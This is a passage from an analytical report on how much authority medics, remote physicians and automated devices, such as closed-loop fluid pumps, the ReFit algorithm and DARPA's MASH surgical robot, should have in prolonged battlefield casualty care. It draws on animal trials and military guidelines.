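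The burn software that Salinas and colleagues tested made its advice easier to accept than to refuse, because users had to explain only their refusals. Military instructions may also encourage acceptance. The Joint Trauma System's *Physicians Form* tells staff to start the Burn Navigator, if they have one, and follow the prompts. The military guideline *Burn Care* gives the same instruction, under a notice that the guideline is no substitute for clinical judgment. A tired nurse or medic could reasonably take the instruction more seriously than the notice.

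The problem gets worse when decisions are more frequent. With burn software, the medic makes one decision an hour, which leaves time to look at the patient. A's pump receives a pressure reading every minute, so approving every new rate could mean sixty decisions an hour. The medic would either stay beside A or start approving rates without looking, and any delay in approval could leave A without needed fluid.

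Supporters can answer that medics should approve fewer, larger decisions. A medic might approve a plan for the next half hour, and the software would request a new decision only if A's condition changed. The software could also require a reason for accepting or refusing an unusually large change. The Army burn unit already had a version of this safeguard, since a licensed provider had to approve recommendations outside its guidelines. But a longer plan lets the machine do more between approvals, which brings the arrangement closer to the automatic control its supporters wanted to avoid.

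Another answer is to have the medic examine C and enter a triage category before seeing the software's suggestion. If both chose "delayed," the medic could move on. If the medic chose "delayed" and the software suggested "immediate," the screen would show both, and the medic would have a specific reason to look at C again. The record would also contain the medic's independent opinion, which would make agreement with the software more informative than a tap on "accept."

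Hiding the risk level until the medic enters an opinion can delay warnings. APPRAISE-HRI displays its risk level continuously, so a medic treating B can glance at the phone and notice that C has moved to level III. A designer could hide only the first suggestion and show later changes immediately, but the medic's later judgments would then no longer be independent. A medic in a hurry could also enter any category just to see the software's suggestion.

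## The case for letting controllers act unless a medic stops them

Under act-unless-vetoed, casualty A's pump resets its own rate after every reading, and the medic steps in only to correct or stop it. Supporters want this for treatment made up of many small adjustments toward a target a person has chosen. Avital and colleagues expect such systems to spread, but write that the systems are not meant to replace clinicians. They argue that closed-loop control saves clinicians more mental work than advice does, because clinicians still have to read advice and act on it.

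Hospital evidence suggests that these adjustments are hard to make by hand, and a medic with three casualties would probably do worse than hospital staff. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* (Sriram, Abar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of intensive care nurses giving norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the vessels. The nurses had detailed instructions to change the dose every minute or two, but took a median of 32 minutes to reach their goals. In a trial of similar drugs, more than two-thirds of hourly pressure readings fell outside the target range.

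Frequent adjustment also makes a single mistake less serious. If A's pump runs 50 milliliters a minute too fast, A receives 50 extra milliliters before the next reading prompts a correction. Over an hour, the same error would add 3 liters. But this works only if the errors vary, because a sensor that always reads 10 mmHg too low will cause the same mistake every minute.

Meanwhile the medic can open C's airway, search B for a second wound or decide who leaves on the first helicopter, none of which the pump can do.

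### How a controller calculates the dose

Many controllers use a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) equation, which also runs cruise control and some insulin pumps:

u(t) = Kp·e(t) + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

Here u(t) is the controller's output at time t, which the software converts into a pump rate. The error, e(t), is the gap between target and measurement, which for a pump that raises blood pressure is the target minus the latest reading. Kp, Ki and Kd are constants that set the weight of each term.

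The proportional term, Kp·e(t), scales with the current shortfall, so a casualty 20 mmHg below target gets twice the response of one 10 mmHg below.

The integral term, Ki·∫e dt, adds up the shortfall since the controller started. If A needs a steady flow of fluid to stay at 65 mmHg, a controller with only the proportional term would deliver nothing at 65, so A's pressure would settle below that, where the shortfall produced enough flow to hold it. The integral term closes that gap by increasing the output for as long as the shortfall lasts. It also lets one controller treat people who respond differently to the same dose.

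The derivative term, Kd·de/dt, depends on how quickly the error is changing. When A's pressure climbs fast, the error shrinks fast, so the term becomes negative and lowers the output before the pressure overshoots.

Sriram's group at Duke University used a Kp of 0.3, a Ki of 0.014 and a Kd of 0.01 in its computer model. If the pressure stays at 55 mmHg, 10 below target, for 60 cycles of one simulated second each, the proportional term is 0.3 × 10, or 3, and the integral term is 0.014 × 10 × 60, or 8.4. The derivative term is zero because the error isn't changing. The output is therefore 11.4 units, up from 3.14 after the first cycle. The units represent a simulated drug effect, not milliliters, and the group used different constants in animals.

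The oxygen control on B's ventilator also adjusts oxygen based on the gap between the reading and the target. It can't go above pure oxygen, but it depends on the finger sensor. Sriram and colleagues note that finger sensor errors in people with darker skin can hide low oxygen, and a controller using such readings would give too little oxygen.

### When the treatment never arrives

Suppose A's pump uses the PID equation and A rolls onto the tubing. The line kinks, no fluid gets through, and the pressure stays at 55. The proportional term remains at 3, but the integral term gains 0.14 every cycle. The output reaches 19.8 units after two minutes and 45 after five, although A's pressure has not changed.

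The worst effect may come after the medic straightens the line. Once A's pressure returns to the target of 65, the proportional term is zero, but the integral term still holds at least the 42 units it built up, so the pump keeps running fast. The integral term falls only when pressure is above target, and at 10 mmHg too high it would take another five minutes to clear 42 units. Engineers call this buildup windup. It is especially risky with fluid, because the pump can't remove what it has delivered and high pressure may dislodge the clots that are slowing A's bleeding.

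A hard limit on the pump's rate solves part of the problem. If the designer caps the output at 15 units, the controller reaches the cap after 86 cycles. But if the integral term keeps growing after that, the pump will stay at its maximum long after A has recovered, so the designer has to limit the integral term as well. Lopez, Marrero Bermudez and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Controller Logics for Automating Vasopressor Administration*, describe an earlier controller that stops adding up the error once the drug reaches its maximum rate. In A's case, that would leave about 12 units in the integral term instead of 42. Their own PID controller shrinks the integral term when the pressure comes within 5 mmHg of target and limits how much the rate can change in one step.

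A limit on the total matters more if the needle has slipped out of the vein and the fluid is collecting in A's arm. The pump runs normally, A's blood pressure doesn't respond, and the rate stays at its cap until the pump reaches the total limit and stops. These limits reduce the harm, but somebody still has to find the fault and get fluid into A's vein.

### Tests on computers, water circuits and pigs

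The Duke researchers first ran 10,000 simulations, in which 95 percent of the simulated patients came within 5 mmHg of their target blood pressure in 294 seconds or less. They then connected the controller to two anesthetized pigs that surgeons were already using for training. One received norepinephrine to raise its blood pressure, and the other received clevidipine to lower it.

After first reaching the target range, pressure stayed within 5 mmHg of target for 56.9 percent of the time with norepinephrine and 93.8 percent with clevidipine. It never settled in the norepinephrine trials. But the two pigs had very different operations. Surgeons removed the first pig's spleen, both kidneys and part of its liver. That pig was cold and probably in hemorrhagic shock, which should be treated with blood. The second had minor keyhole surgery and started with normal blood pressure. The researchers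 also changed the constants between trials. Their results show that the equipment can control pressure in a living animal, but they are little guide to how often it would succeed in a casualty.

In *Hardware-in-Loop Comparison of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers for the Autonomous Management of Hypotension*, Snider, Berard and colleagues (2022) at the U.S. Army Institute of Surgical Research compared four kinds of controller on a water circuit that imitates how a pig's blood pressure responds to fluid. They tuned each kind twice, once to reach the target pressure fast and once to avoid overshooting it.

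The simplest kind, a decision table, shows how much tuning matters. When the target pressure is 65 mmHg and the reading is 52, the aggressive table runs the pump at its full 500 milliliters a minute, while the cautious table runs it at 300. An aggressive controller based on fuzzy logic, which treats "low" as a matter of degree and blends several rules, performed best overall. It used both the pressure and its recent trend.

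In the hardest test, the simulated bleeding grew worse and never stopped. Four of the eight controllers kept blood pressure within 5 mmHg of the target for less than 20 percent of the time, while the other four did so for more than 70 percent. The aggressive versions generally did better, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the ideal way to raise a bleeding patient's blood pressure. Whoever tunes A's pump is therefore making a medical judgment, and a medic who can only start and stop the pump has to accept that judgment.

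The institute's adaptive controller gives some fluid, measures how far the animal's pressure rises, and sets the next rate to raise it by about 6 mmHg a minute. If 100 milliliters raised A's pressure by 5 mmHg, for instance, the next minute's dose would be 120 milliliters. In Snider, Vega and colleagues (2024), *In vivo evaluation of an adaptive resuscitation controller*, the controller treated the twelve pigs that survived the initial bleeding. Whole blood brought them to target pressure in an average of two minutes. Their pressure was above target or no more than 5 mmHg below it for 93 percent of the treatment period. That figure drops to 78 percent if overshoot also counts as an error.

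The researchers then bled the pigs again and gave them only salt solution. The average flow rose from about 30 milliliters a minute to 52. In some pigs, extra fluid stopped raising the pressure, but the controller had no rule for stopping. One pig's heart failed while the controller, working as programmed, was infusing at a high rate to reach its target pressure.

Those pigs had their blood pressure read continuously through a catheter in an artery, which few medics could place in the field. When Rodgers and colleagues limited the controllers to one reading a minute, the adaptive controller and a fuzzy-logic controller still kept pressure no more than 5 mmHg below target 95 and 96 percent of the time, respectively. Their software filled the gaps between readings by extrapolating from the last two, which added noise.

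The readings still came from the artery. A real cuff on the pigs' tails produced a reading only 72 percent of the time and was within 10 mmHg of the true pressure just 54.5 percent of the time. It failed most often when pressure was low. A cuff should fit a soldier's arm better than a pig's tail, but cuffs also work poorly at low pressure in people, so A's pump could stop getting readings when A needed fluid most.

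Fluid alone may not be enough for such a casualty, so the Army group is also developing controllers for norepinephrine. *Development of a vasopressor control module for testing hemorrhagic shock resuscitation controllers* (Berard, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a module built to imitate the drug's effect. Lopez and colleagues used it to test ten versions of the controller on the water circuit. Some overshot the target and others never reached it, but three did well enough for further testing.

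The Duke and Army studies didn't compare their controllers with people. A few groups have begun to do so. Ahmed's *Expert Care, No Expert Needed* describes one at Johns Hopkins University that assigned six pigs to automatic treatment and six to expert-guided treatment.

### Changing the treatment without stopping the loop

A medic who wants to change what the pump is doing doesn't necessarily want to take over all its work. Snider and colleagues use the term "hybrid" for controllers that run automatically but let the user change the output or the target without stopping and resetting the controller.

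Their own pig study shows the value of this. The researchers watched the pressure in the large veins near the heart, which rises when the heart is struggling with too much fluid. If it passed 15 mmHg, they were to lower the controller's target, first to the animal's own baseline and then by 2 mmHg at a time until the venous pressure was stable. They did this for two pigs during the second resuscitation, so the automatic system's results depended partly on the people supervising it. A medic in the field would seldom have that measurement and would rely on cruder signs, such as A becoming short of breath.

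With a hybrid pump, the medic could respond by lowering A's target from 65 to 60 mmHg and going back to C.

Changing the output is more complicated. Suppose the medic sets a fixed rate of 100 milliliters a minute while moving A to a stretcher. The designer has to decide when automatic control resumes, and the screen should show the medic how long the fixed rate will last. The software should stop adding to the integral term while the rate is fixed. Otherwise the pump will resume with a large stored correction for a shortfall that the medic was already treating.

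### When one program manages several devices

A casualty may need more than one automatic device. *Supervisory Algorithm for Autonomous Hemodynamic Management Systems* (Snider, Vega and colleagues, 2022) describes software that manages a self-tightening tourniquet and a fluid pump together. The researchers tested it on a water circuit with a silicone arm. After the initial treatment, the software checked every 15 seconds whether the tourniquet had loosened or the pressure had dropped below 85 mmHg. When the researchers loosened the tourniquet, the software detected the new bleeding and began tightening again within 30 seconds. It also restored the pressure after simulated internal bleeding, which a tourniquet cannot stop.

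The fluid controller had a rule for detecting hidden bleeding. If the pressure took twice as long as predicted to rise, the controller flagged a suspected hemorrhage and ran the pump at full speed, which was 1,200 milliliters a minute in these tests. It detected a bleed of 360 milliliters a minute almost continuously but rarely detected one of 120. The rule could also misfire if fluid were leaking into A's arm, because the pressure would rise slowly and the pump would force more fluid into the wrong place.

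Two devices can also work against each other. Suppose A needs a ventilator that automatically adjusts its air pressure as well as its oxygen. Higher air pressure can help A's lungs but slow the return of blood to the heart, which lowers blood pressure. The pump responds by giving more fluid. Some of that fluid may leak into the lungs and make the ventilator raise its pressure again, so A could get worse even though both devices were working correctly.

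Supervisory software could break this cycle, but Snider and colleagues say the rules for settling such conflicts are still unclear. Avital and colleagues expect the software to change the targets of the devices under it, for example by allowing more fluid when the ventilator needs higher pressure. In the fluid systems they reviewed, a person always set the target. If software can change targets too, it could undo a medic's override. The medic might lower A's fluid target, only for the software to raise it at the next check, 15 seconds later. A target set by the medic should therefore stay in place until the medic releases it, and the software should warn of any conflict that target causes.

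### Whether limits should bind the medic

Hard limits apply to the controller. Whether the pump should also block a medic from exceeding them is a separate decision, and hospital experience gives some support for blocking. Sriram and colleagues cite a study that found errors in 60 percent of infusions from programmable pumps, including staff bypassing the preset dose limits and selecting the wrong concentration or rate. A medic who has been awake for thirty hours could easily make a similar mistake, such as typing 200 instead of 20. Most of the hospital errors did no harm, but the same mistake with a powerful blood pressure drug could kill an unstable patient.

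But the limits may be wrong for a particular casualty. In the Duke norepinephrine trials, the researchers raised the maximum rate whenever the controller had reached it in the previous trial. Casualty A could be losing blood faster than the pump can replace it within its limit. The medic, who can see the blood-soaked dressing and has two more units of blood to give, would have good reason to exceed the limit.

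A pump can't really stop the medic from giving more fluid. If it won't deliver more, the medic can squeeze in a second bag by hand, and the pump won't record that volume.

After the medic confirms the dose, the pump could let them exceed the controller's limit for one dose or a few minutes, count the extra fluid in its total, and then restore the original limit. This would be safer than permanently raising the limit from 150 to 300 milliliters a minute, which would let the controller use the higher rate all night. The pump could still block entries that no casualty could need, such as ten times the largest dose in the protocol. This would catch the worst typing errors without preventing the medic from treating an unusual patient. The hospital evidence doesn't settle how high to set that cutoff for a medic working alone, because it comes from pumps that staff programmed by hand on wards.

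### From an anesthetized pig to a moving soldier

Critics can reasonably object that good results in pigs don't show that a controller is safe for a wounded soldier, who may be awake, moving, in pain and still bleeding. The Army's pigs lay anesthetized on a table, and the researchers stopped drawing blood before the controller began treatment. Anesthesia also affected the results, because the animals' blood pressure and response to fluid changed when staff adjusted the drugs.

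Movement can mislead a controller even when every part of it works. An arterial pressure sensor has to stay level with the heart. If soldiers lift A's stretcher 20 centimeters and leave the sensor where it was, the fluid in the tubing adds about 15 mmHg to the reading. A true pressure of 52 appears as 67, and a pump with a target of 65 stops giving fluid. A medic might notice that A is pale and confused and distrust the reading, but the controller has nothing to check it against unless its designers have given it a second measurement.

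Some animal studies come closer to field conditions. *Autonomous precision resuscitation during ground and air transport* (2024) describes the ReFit transport tests on pigs with bleeding liver injuries. These tests answer part of the objection about movement, though not in human patients. Published results can also leave out the failures that matter most to a medic. In *Comparative Assessment of In Vivo and In Silico Evaluation*, researchers used a fluid controller on thirteen pigs and excluded two because of hardware problems. Excluding them makes sense in a study of how well the control method works, but a medic must still treat the casualty when a pump breaks.

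Supporters can argue for introducing automatic control in stages, starting where someone can intervene at once, without claiming that the animal results prove safety. Avital and colleagues expect the operating room to come first, because an anesthesiologist watches the patient there throughout. Sriram and colleagues also assume that critically ill patients will usually have a clinician close by, and they list military transport as a possible later use, once researchers have properly validated the system. Before medics could use A's pump, its makers would need to test it with a real cuff on patients who are moving and still bleeding, and with a medic who has other casualties to treat. The tests so far support using an automatic pump with a clinician beside it, but medics would need it more when no clinician is free to watch it.

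## The case for giving a remote physician the final word

If no clinician can stay beside casualty A's pump, a physician could supervise it remotely, monitoring A's blood pressure and the pump's rate over a data link and talking to the medic by radio. The physician would be able to overrule both the medic and the machine. This would extend the authority military physicians already have, since medics work under medical direction even when no physician is on the radio.

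### From standing orders to remote control

Standing orders are instructions that a physician approves before anyone is hurt. The Army Department of Aviation Medicine's *2026 SMOG*, a set of guidelines for flight paramedics, uses them. Each unit's medical director, a physician, adapts the protocols to the unit's mission and training. Paramedics should then give drugs as listed unless the director or a supervising physician orders otherwise. The *2023 SMOG* states the underlying principle that emergency care before hospital is the practice of medicine, and that non-physicians provide it under authority that a physician has delegated.

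In a live consultation, the medic describes the casualty and the physician responds. U.S. forces run a telephone line for this, ADVISOR, which connects deployed caregivers with specialists in critical care, burns, trauma surgery and other fields, according to the Joint Trauma System's *AD.VI.S.OR* page. The medic still has to carry out what they decide.

With direct remote control, the physician changes the pump's target or the ventilator's oxygen over the link. The medic can keep working on casualty C, and nobody can mishear "fifteen" as "fifty". But the medic may return to A without knowing that the target has changed, and the physician can't see whether the needle is still in A's vein. If the link fails just after the physician raises the rate, the physician can't lower it.

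### When a medic has to call

The Joint Trauma System's *Telemedicine Guidance in the Deployed Setting* (2023) advises caregivers to consider calling when they are unsure of the diagnosis or the best plan. It also lists signs that justify an emergency call, including a shock index above 1, meaning the heart rate is higher than the systolic blood pressure (the peak pressure with each heartbeat). If A's heart rate is 120 and systolic pressure is 80, the index is 1.5, so the medic should call. Other signs include a systolic pressure below 90 or an oxygen saturation below 88 percent, if it lasts more than half an hour or is getting worse quickly.

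These triggers are recommendations, and caregivers may call whenever they think a patient's condition requires it. Lifesaving treatment comes first, and the medic should never go for help if that means leaving a casualty who might get worse. A teammate can make the call instead. The Joint Trauma System's *Clinical Practice Guidelines Index* still listed this guidance in July 2026, along with *Prolonged Casualty Care Guidelines* (Remley, Loos and Riesberg, 2021), the military's baseline guidelines for extended care.

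Some civilian paramedics have less choice about calling a physician. CEPCP's *Paramedic Clinical Notes* (2026), from a Canadian program that oversees paramedics, lists situations in which advanced paramedics must call one, and warns that the phone may ring 15 to 20 times as the call passes from one physician to the next. A medic with three casualties may not be able to wait that long. The military's *Virtual Critical Care Consultation Guide* (2024) tells medics who get no answer to try the next number on their plan or call back in 5 to 10 minutes. If A's pump is running at 100 milliliters a minute, A will receive 500 milliliters to a liter before the second call.

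### Who answers for the treatment

Under the telemedicine guidance, the specialist on the telephone makes recommendations, and the local caregiver is ultimately responsible for the safety and quality of care. But the Joint Trauma System's *Interfacility Transport of Patients Between Medical Treatment Facilities* (2025) counts real-time guidance by telecommunication as medical direction, which it defines as an authority that includes enforcing the standard of care. A medic could reasonably be unsure whether the physician on the line is giving advice or an order.

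The transport guideline ranks the physicians who may direct care during a move, starting with the sending physician, then the receiving physician, and then the transport unit's medical director. This ranking would help if two physicians wanted different targets for A, but it doesn't address a medic who disagrees with all of them. It also assumes that A is moving between treatment facilities, and there may be no sending physician at the point of injury. The rules are American, and other NATO members may have different ones.

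Maryland's civilian rules leave more of the responsibility with the physician. The Code of Maryland Regulations' *Limitations upon Delegation* bars an emergency medical provider from accepting ultimate responsibility for diagnosis or treatment from a physician, except as standing orders allow. A military that gave remote physicians the final word would likewise have to leave more of the responsibility with them. Otherwise the medic would remain responsible for a fluid rate that someone else had set, perhaps without telling the medic.

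### What the physician knows and what the medic knows

The main argument for the physician is training. A critical care specialist has managed far more patients in shock than most medics have. Figures cited by the Joint Trauma System show that patients treated by critical care flight paramedics during the war in Afghanistan had a 66 percent lower risk of dying within 48 hours than patients treated by basic-level emergency medical technicians. This suggests that expertise saves lives, but those paramedics were in the aircraft with their patients, so the figures don't show how much expertise helps over a radio link.

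A remote physician can also watch several patients at once. While the medic is opening C's airway, the physician may notice that B has needed more oxygen every few minutes and that A's pump is close to its maximum rate. The Joint Trauma System says that remote critical care teams can also reduce the medic's paperwork and help local staff take turns resting. The physician is away from the fighting and has probably slept, which should help with decisions that take thought.

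But the medic can feel that A's belly is tight and swollen, which won't appear on the physician's screen. According to the Joint Trauma System, the hardest and most dangerous part of teleconsultation is giving accurate advice without examining the patient, because wrong information can lead to a bad recommendation. Real consultations average three live conversations, often with messages in between, and the advice may change as missing details arrive. The Joint Trauma System also states that nobody has reported an adverse outcome from military teleconsultation. This is encouraging, but when a badly wounded person dies, it would be hard to tell whether bad advice was the cause.

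Medics control how they divide their time among casualties. An order to check casualty A's blood pressure by hand every five minutes may be good medicine for A, but it takes the medic away from casualties B and C. A physician who has heard only about A would be making a triage decision without knowing it. The physician also can't judge whether it's safe for the medic and casualties to stay where they are.

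A remote physician's training is less useful if the physician doesn't know what the medic can do. *A Model for Operational Medical Direction*, a 2025 AMSUS conference session, listed the lack of a standard scope of practice for Army medics as one of the problems. Medics may differ, for example, in whether they know how to give blood. Practicing together would help, and *Teleconsultation in Prolonged Field Care Position Paper* (Vasios, Pamplin and colleagues, 2017) recommends that medics hold exercises with the consultants they plan to call, using the same scripts and charts they would use in the field.

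Live direction by a physician also has to work better than good standing orders, which don't need a communications link. The Joint Trauma System cites a study of prehospital care in which protocols led to slightly better decisions and less time at the scene than live direction. That finding supports using standing orders for routine decisions and calling a physician only for cases the orders don't cover.

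### Trials of remote guidance

Remote guidance has done well in simulations. In *Evaluation of Contingency Telemedical Support to Improve Casualty Care* (2014), teams treated a simulated trauma casualty with or without live remote help. They had to complete critical actions such as securing the airway, controlling bleeding from a limb and keeping the casualty warm. Teams with remote help took 12 minutes, compared with 18 for unassisted teams, 75 percent of which didn't complete every action. The participants were primary care providers without emergency training, so the trial doesn't show how much a combat medic would gain. A medic may already know how to control bleeding but need help with a ventilator.

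The *Randomized controlled trial of telementoring* tested a situation closer to prolonged care. Researchers at two centers assigned clinicians with little critical care experience to treat a simulated patient with pneumonia and failing lungs, with or without telemedicine support. Each worked in an imaginary remote clinic with one assistant who had no medical training. The 11 clinicians with support performed better on a measure that combined the accuracy, reliability and efficiency of their care. But each clinician had only one patient, and clinicians usually have more time to discuss treatment for pneumonia than for bleeding.

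In actual use, teleconsultation changes local caregivers' evacuation plans in more than half of cases, according to the Joint Trauma System. This shows that remote advice has a large influence, but not how often the new plan was better or what happened when a caregiver thought the specialist was wrong. Both simulation trials compared having help with having none, so they support making a physician available but don't test whether the physician should be able to overrule the medic.

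### The Army's simulated evacuation study

An Army study goes further by including remote control. USAISR, the Army's surgical research institute, designed the study with the Army's aeromedical laboratory at Fort Rucker, Alabama. Combat medics treat a simulated casualty in a cramped mock-up of an evacuation vehicle. Each medic completes three 30-minute sessions in random order, with conventional care in one, telemedicine and remote management of the equipment in another, and closed-loop fluid control in a third.

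This is a crossover design, in which researchers compare each medic's results across all three sessions. An unusually quick medic should be quick in every session, so the difference won't be mistaken for an effect of the equipment. But medics may improve with practice, and if everyone used the closed loop last, it would look better than it was, so the researchers randomize the order.

The researchers planned to measure how long the medics took to bring systolic pressure to 100 mmHg and how far it then strayed from that target. They would also count the medical tasks each medic completed and measure workload and trust in the technology by questionnaire. These measures should show whether remote control kept A's pressure steady but left the medic no more time for other tasks.

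USAISR planned to enroll nine medics and collect data in summer 2026. A rehearsal in February tested the procedures but produced no research data. The institute expected to publish a full report by fall 2026, but no results appear to be public as of early October. Based on earlier research with clinicians, the researchers expect lower workload and more efficient care.

With nine participants, the study could detect large differences but might miss modest ones. Its medics also use remote support and closed-loop control in separate sessions, so they won't have to choose between a physician who wants less fluid and a controller that is giving more.

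### Three views of casualty A

Such a disagreement could easily happen. In this invented example, A's pump has a target of 65 mmHg and the latest reading is 54, so the controller raises the rate from 60 to 120 milliliters a minute. The physician sees that A has already received 1,800 milliliters of salt solution and orders the rate lowered to 30, because more would dilute the substances that help A's blood clot. Meanwhile, the medic lifts the blanket and finds fresh blood coming through the dressing. It wasn't there four minutes ago, when the medic described A to the physician.

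Over the next ten minutes, the controller's rate would give A 1,200 milliliters and the physician's would give 300. The controller has correctly detected low pressure but has no information about the cause. The physician's concern about dilution still applies, perhaps more strongly, but the physician based the order on a description that is now outdated. The medic has the newest information, but seeing fresh blood doesn't prove that A needs more salt solution. A probably needs someone to press on the wound and replace the salt solution with blood, if the medic has any.

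The medic should therefore press on the wound and tell the physician about the bleeding before arguing about the rate. The physician may then change the order, which would resolve the disagreement. If they still disagree, or the physician has moved on to another call, they need a rule for who decides.

### Choosing a rule of precedence

The simplest rule is that the physician's order prevails. Civilian ambulance services come close to this. The San Francisco EMS Agency's draft *Physician On-Scene* (2026) gives final authority over a disputed treatment to the physician at the base hospital, whom crews reach remotely. Under this rule, the pump in A's case would drop to 30 milliliters a minute. The rule makes clear who is in charge, but here it would enforce an order the physician gave before the new bleeding began. It would be safer if the medic's report of an important change suspended the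 order until the physician confirmed it.

The San Francisco draft also says that when medical personnel at the scene disagree, the most conservative decision stands until the base physician gives instructions. This rule works well when one option is clearly more cautious, such as waiting to give a sedative. It is little help with A, because less fluid protects against dilution but more fluid protects against shock. The medical director would have to decide beforehand which risk matters more at a given pressure.

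Another possible rule is that the last person with hands on the patient decides. It works without a radio and favors the person with the most direct information. In this example, the medic would set the rate. But ten minutes later the medic may be working on C and relying on memory of A's condition, while the physician has live readings from A. If another soldier is pressing on A's wound, the rule, taken literally, would put that soldier in charge of the pump.

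Civilian systems limit the authority of whoever happens to be present, even a physician. San Francisco's draft lets a bystander physician take full responsibility only if they stay with the patient until a hospital physician takes over. The Code of Maryland Regulations lets a physician at the scene direct the crew, but a base station or a system medical director must approve any departure from the state's protocols. These rules prevent strangers from taking over, which is less of a concern with a unit's own medic. They still suggest that a hands-on rule should name the medic and end that medic's authority when they move to another casualty.

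A third option is to let the physician set targets and the medic stop the machine at any time. The physician could lower A's target from 65 to 60, and the controller would work out the rate. If the medic found that the needle had slipped out, they could stop the pump without asking permission. This division suits what each of them knows, because the physician has the medical training to choose a target and the medic is there to notice a displaced needle.

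But if A is bleeding heavily and the physician's target is too low, stopping the pump makes things worse, so the medic also needs authority to give a limited amount of extra fluid or blood. The physician can grant this in a standing order that allows, for example, one unit of blood for visible new bleeding, followed by a call. The Joint Trauma System already advises crews to discuss likely departures from protocol with the sending physician before a move, partly so that they can pack the right supplies.

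The divided rule also has to cover restarting. If the medic stops A's pump to change a bag and the physician restarts it remotely, the pump could push air or fluid through an open line. If someone at A's side stops the pump, only someone at A's side should be able to restart it. The physician could still ask for a restart and explain why, and the pump could alert the medic that A is receiving nothing. The physician would have the final word on the target, but not on whether the pump runs, which the medic would decide.

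## The case for delegating care when no medic is free

Suppose the radio fails and the medic has to carry casualty B to a vehicle 300 meters away. For the next forty minutes, nobody can approve casualty A's fluid, stop it or change its target. Supporters of delegation argue that A's pump should then control the treatment on its own, because otherwise A will get none.

Umlauf, Remley and colleagues argue in *Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems in Resource-Limited Environments to Save Lives* that medics in a large war will have to make complex triage decisions over and over. They present AI support as a way to save lives and reduce moral injury, the lasting distress people can feel after acting against their own values.

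The argument assumes that nobody else can help A. If a soldier with a minor wound can sit with A, press on the dressing and shout for the medic, the machine has to provide better care than that soldier can.

### Three hours of treatment by algorithm

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University have been working on TRACIR (Trauma Care in a Rucksack), a backpack that a drone could deliver and that could treat a casualty by itself. Artur Dubrawski, who led Carnegie Mellon's part of the project, says in the university's *Autonomous Trauma Care Extends ‘Golden Hour’ for Saving Lives* that the original vision was for someone to toss the pack next to a wounded soldier, where it would open, crawl on top of the soldier and start treatment.

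The researchers have so far tested ReFit, the algorithm that would choose the treatment. ReFit controls four pumps, which deliver whole blood, calcium, salt solution and norepinephrine. It works in 15-minute cycles instead of continually recalculating a rate. In each cycle, it treats for five minutes, waits five for the body to respond, and spends the last five reassessing blood pressure and heart rate.

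*Autonomous precision resuscitation during ground and air transport* describes the rules ReFit follows. ReFit checks for a mean pressure below 60 mmHg and a heart rate above 110. It first gives 250 milliliters of blood, then calcium, then another 250 milliliters of blood if the animal still needs it. After that, it bases the dose of salt solution on how much the pulse pressure (the difference between the highest and lowest pressure in each heartbeat) varies as the ventilator fills the lungs. A large variation suggests that more fluid would help the heart pump more blood.

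If the variation is below 10 percent, ReFit gives no fluid. It gives 5 milliliters per kilogram of body weight from 10 to 30 percent, 8 from 30 to 50 percent, and 10 above 50 percent. An 80-kilogram casualty with a variation of 35 percent would get 640 milliliters. At 8 percent the same casualty would get none, even with low blood pressure, and ReFit would rely on norepinephrine instead. The Army's adaptive controller lacked a rule like this. The Pittsburgh researchers acknowledge that they chose the cutoffs arbitrarily.

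The researchers cut the livers of 15 anesthetized pigs and treated 12 of them with ReFit. All 12 were stable about three hours after the injury. Four of these traveled by helicopter, two of them after an ambulance ride, and the safety officers on board never adjusted the treatment. Of the three untreated pigs, two died within an hour and the third was still in shock at three hours. This comparison may overstate ReFit's benefit, because the researchers packed the livers of only the treated pigs with surgical pads and closed only their abdomens. Packing slows bleeding and requires a surgeon. Carnegie Mellon University's announcement claims three to five hours of treatment, which is longer than the published study reports.

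ReFit needs a catheter in an artery. It also needs the patient to be on a ventilator, because variation in pulse pressure is a poorer guide when people breathe for themselves. It treats shock from blood loss or slack blood vessels, but not an injured heart or air trapped in the chest, so somebody has to rule those out first. A medic would therefore have to do a good deal of skilled work before leaving A with ReFit, and couldn't just toss down a backpack and go.

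On one of the helicopter trips, the cable carrying a pig's blood pressure signal came loose as the team moved the animal out of the ambulance. ReFit had no alarm, and the team took 10 minutes to notice and another 15 to restart the system after fixing the cable. Norepinephrine kept flowing at the last rate throughout, and the pig's pressure was above target when the readings returned. The researchers have since added a disconnection alarm and more secure connections, but an alarm is of little use to A if the medic is 300 meters away.

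CRUISE, ReFit's successor, handles a lost signal differently. Its noninvasive monitor can lose the signal when blood pressure is very low, so a backup algorithm gives fluid and pressure-raising drugs until the signal returns. *A Closed Loop Resuscitation System Driven by Non-invasive Parameters Restores Perfusion* (Poropatich, 2026) reports that the backup started in every pig, an average of 8.6 minutes after the injury, and all recovered from shock. The presentation doesn't give the number of pigs.

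Continuing treatment made sense for those pigs because the researchers knew they were bleeding. With a soldier, the sensor may just have slipped off a finger, in which case the backup would treat a casualty whose blood pressure was fine. The Pittsburgh team plans an observational study in patients and a usability study with an Air Force medical unit in San Antonio.

### A robot that decides whether to operate

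Fluid gives A more time, but A will keep bleeding until someone closes the torn vessel. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) wants robots to do this without a surgeon. Its program solicitation, *Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage (MASH)* (2025), estimates that 24 percent of battlefield deaths in recent conflicts were potentially survivable. Torso bleeding that direct pressure could not stop contributed to 60 percent of those deaths, or about one in seven of all battlefield deaths.

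A MASH system would use sensors to find the bleeding, then send instruments through the blood vessels or into the abdomen to stop it for at least 48 hours. The program covers only the abdomen and pelvis, and excludes injuries that would kill within 30 minutes because the robot could not help in time.

Unlike the case of the unattended pump, MASH assumes that a medic is present, but it delegates care because nobody there knows how to perform surgery. The medic positions the robot, changes its tools, moves a scanner over the body and gives the casualty blood. The solicitation requires the system to locate the bleeding, choose the treatment and decide whether to treat. The program's web page, DARPA's *Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage*, calls the medic "part of the system" and rules out any role in decisions about the procedure.

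That is a good reason to let the robot choose which vessel to close, because a medic who can't interpret the scan has little basis for disagreeing. It is a weaker reason to let the robot decide whether to operate, because the medic may know that the last vehicle leaves in ten minutes or that C needs the robot more. The casualty may also not be bleeding internally, in which case operating would add an injury. DARPA says that in more than 10 percent of evacuations for suspected torso hemorrhage in the wars after 2001, the casualty turned out not to have it.

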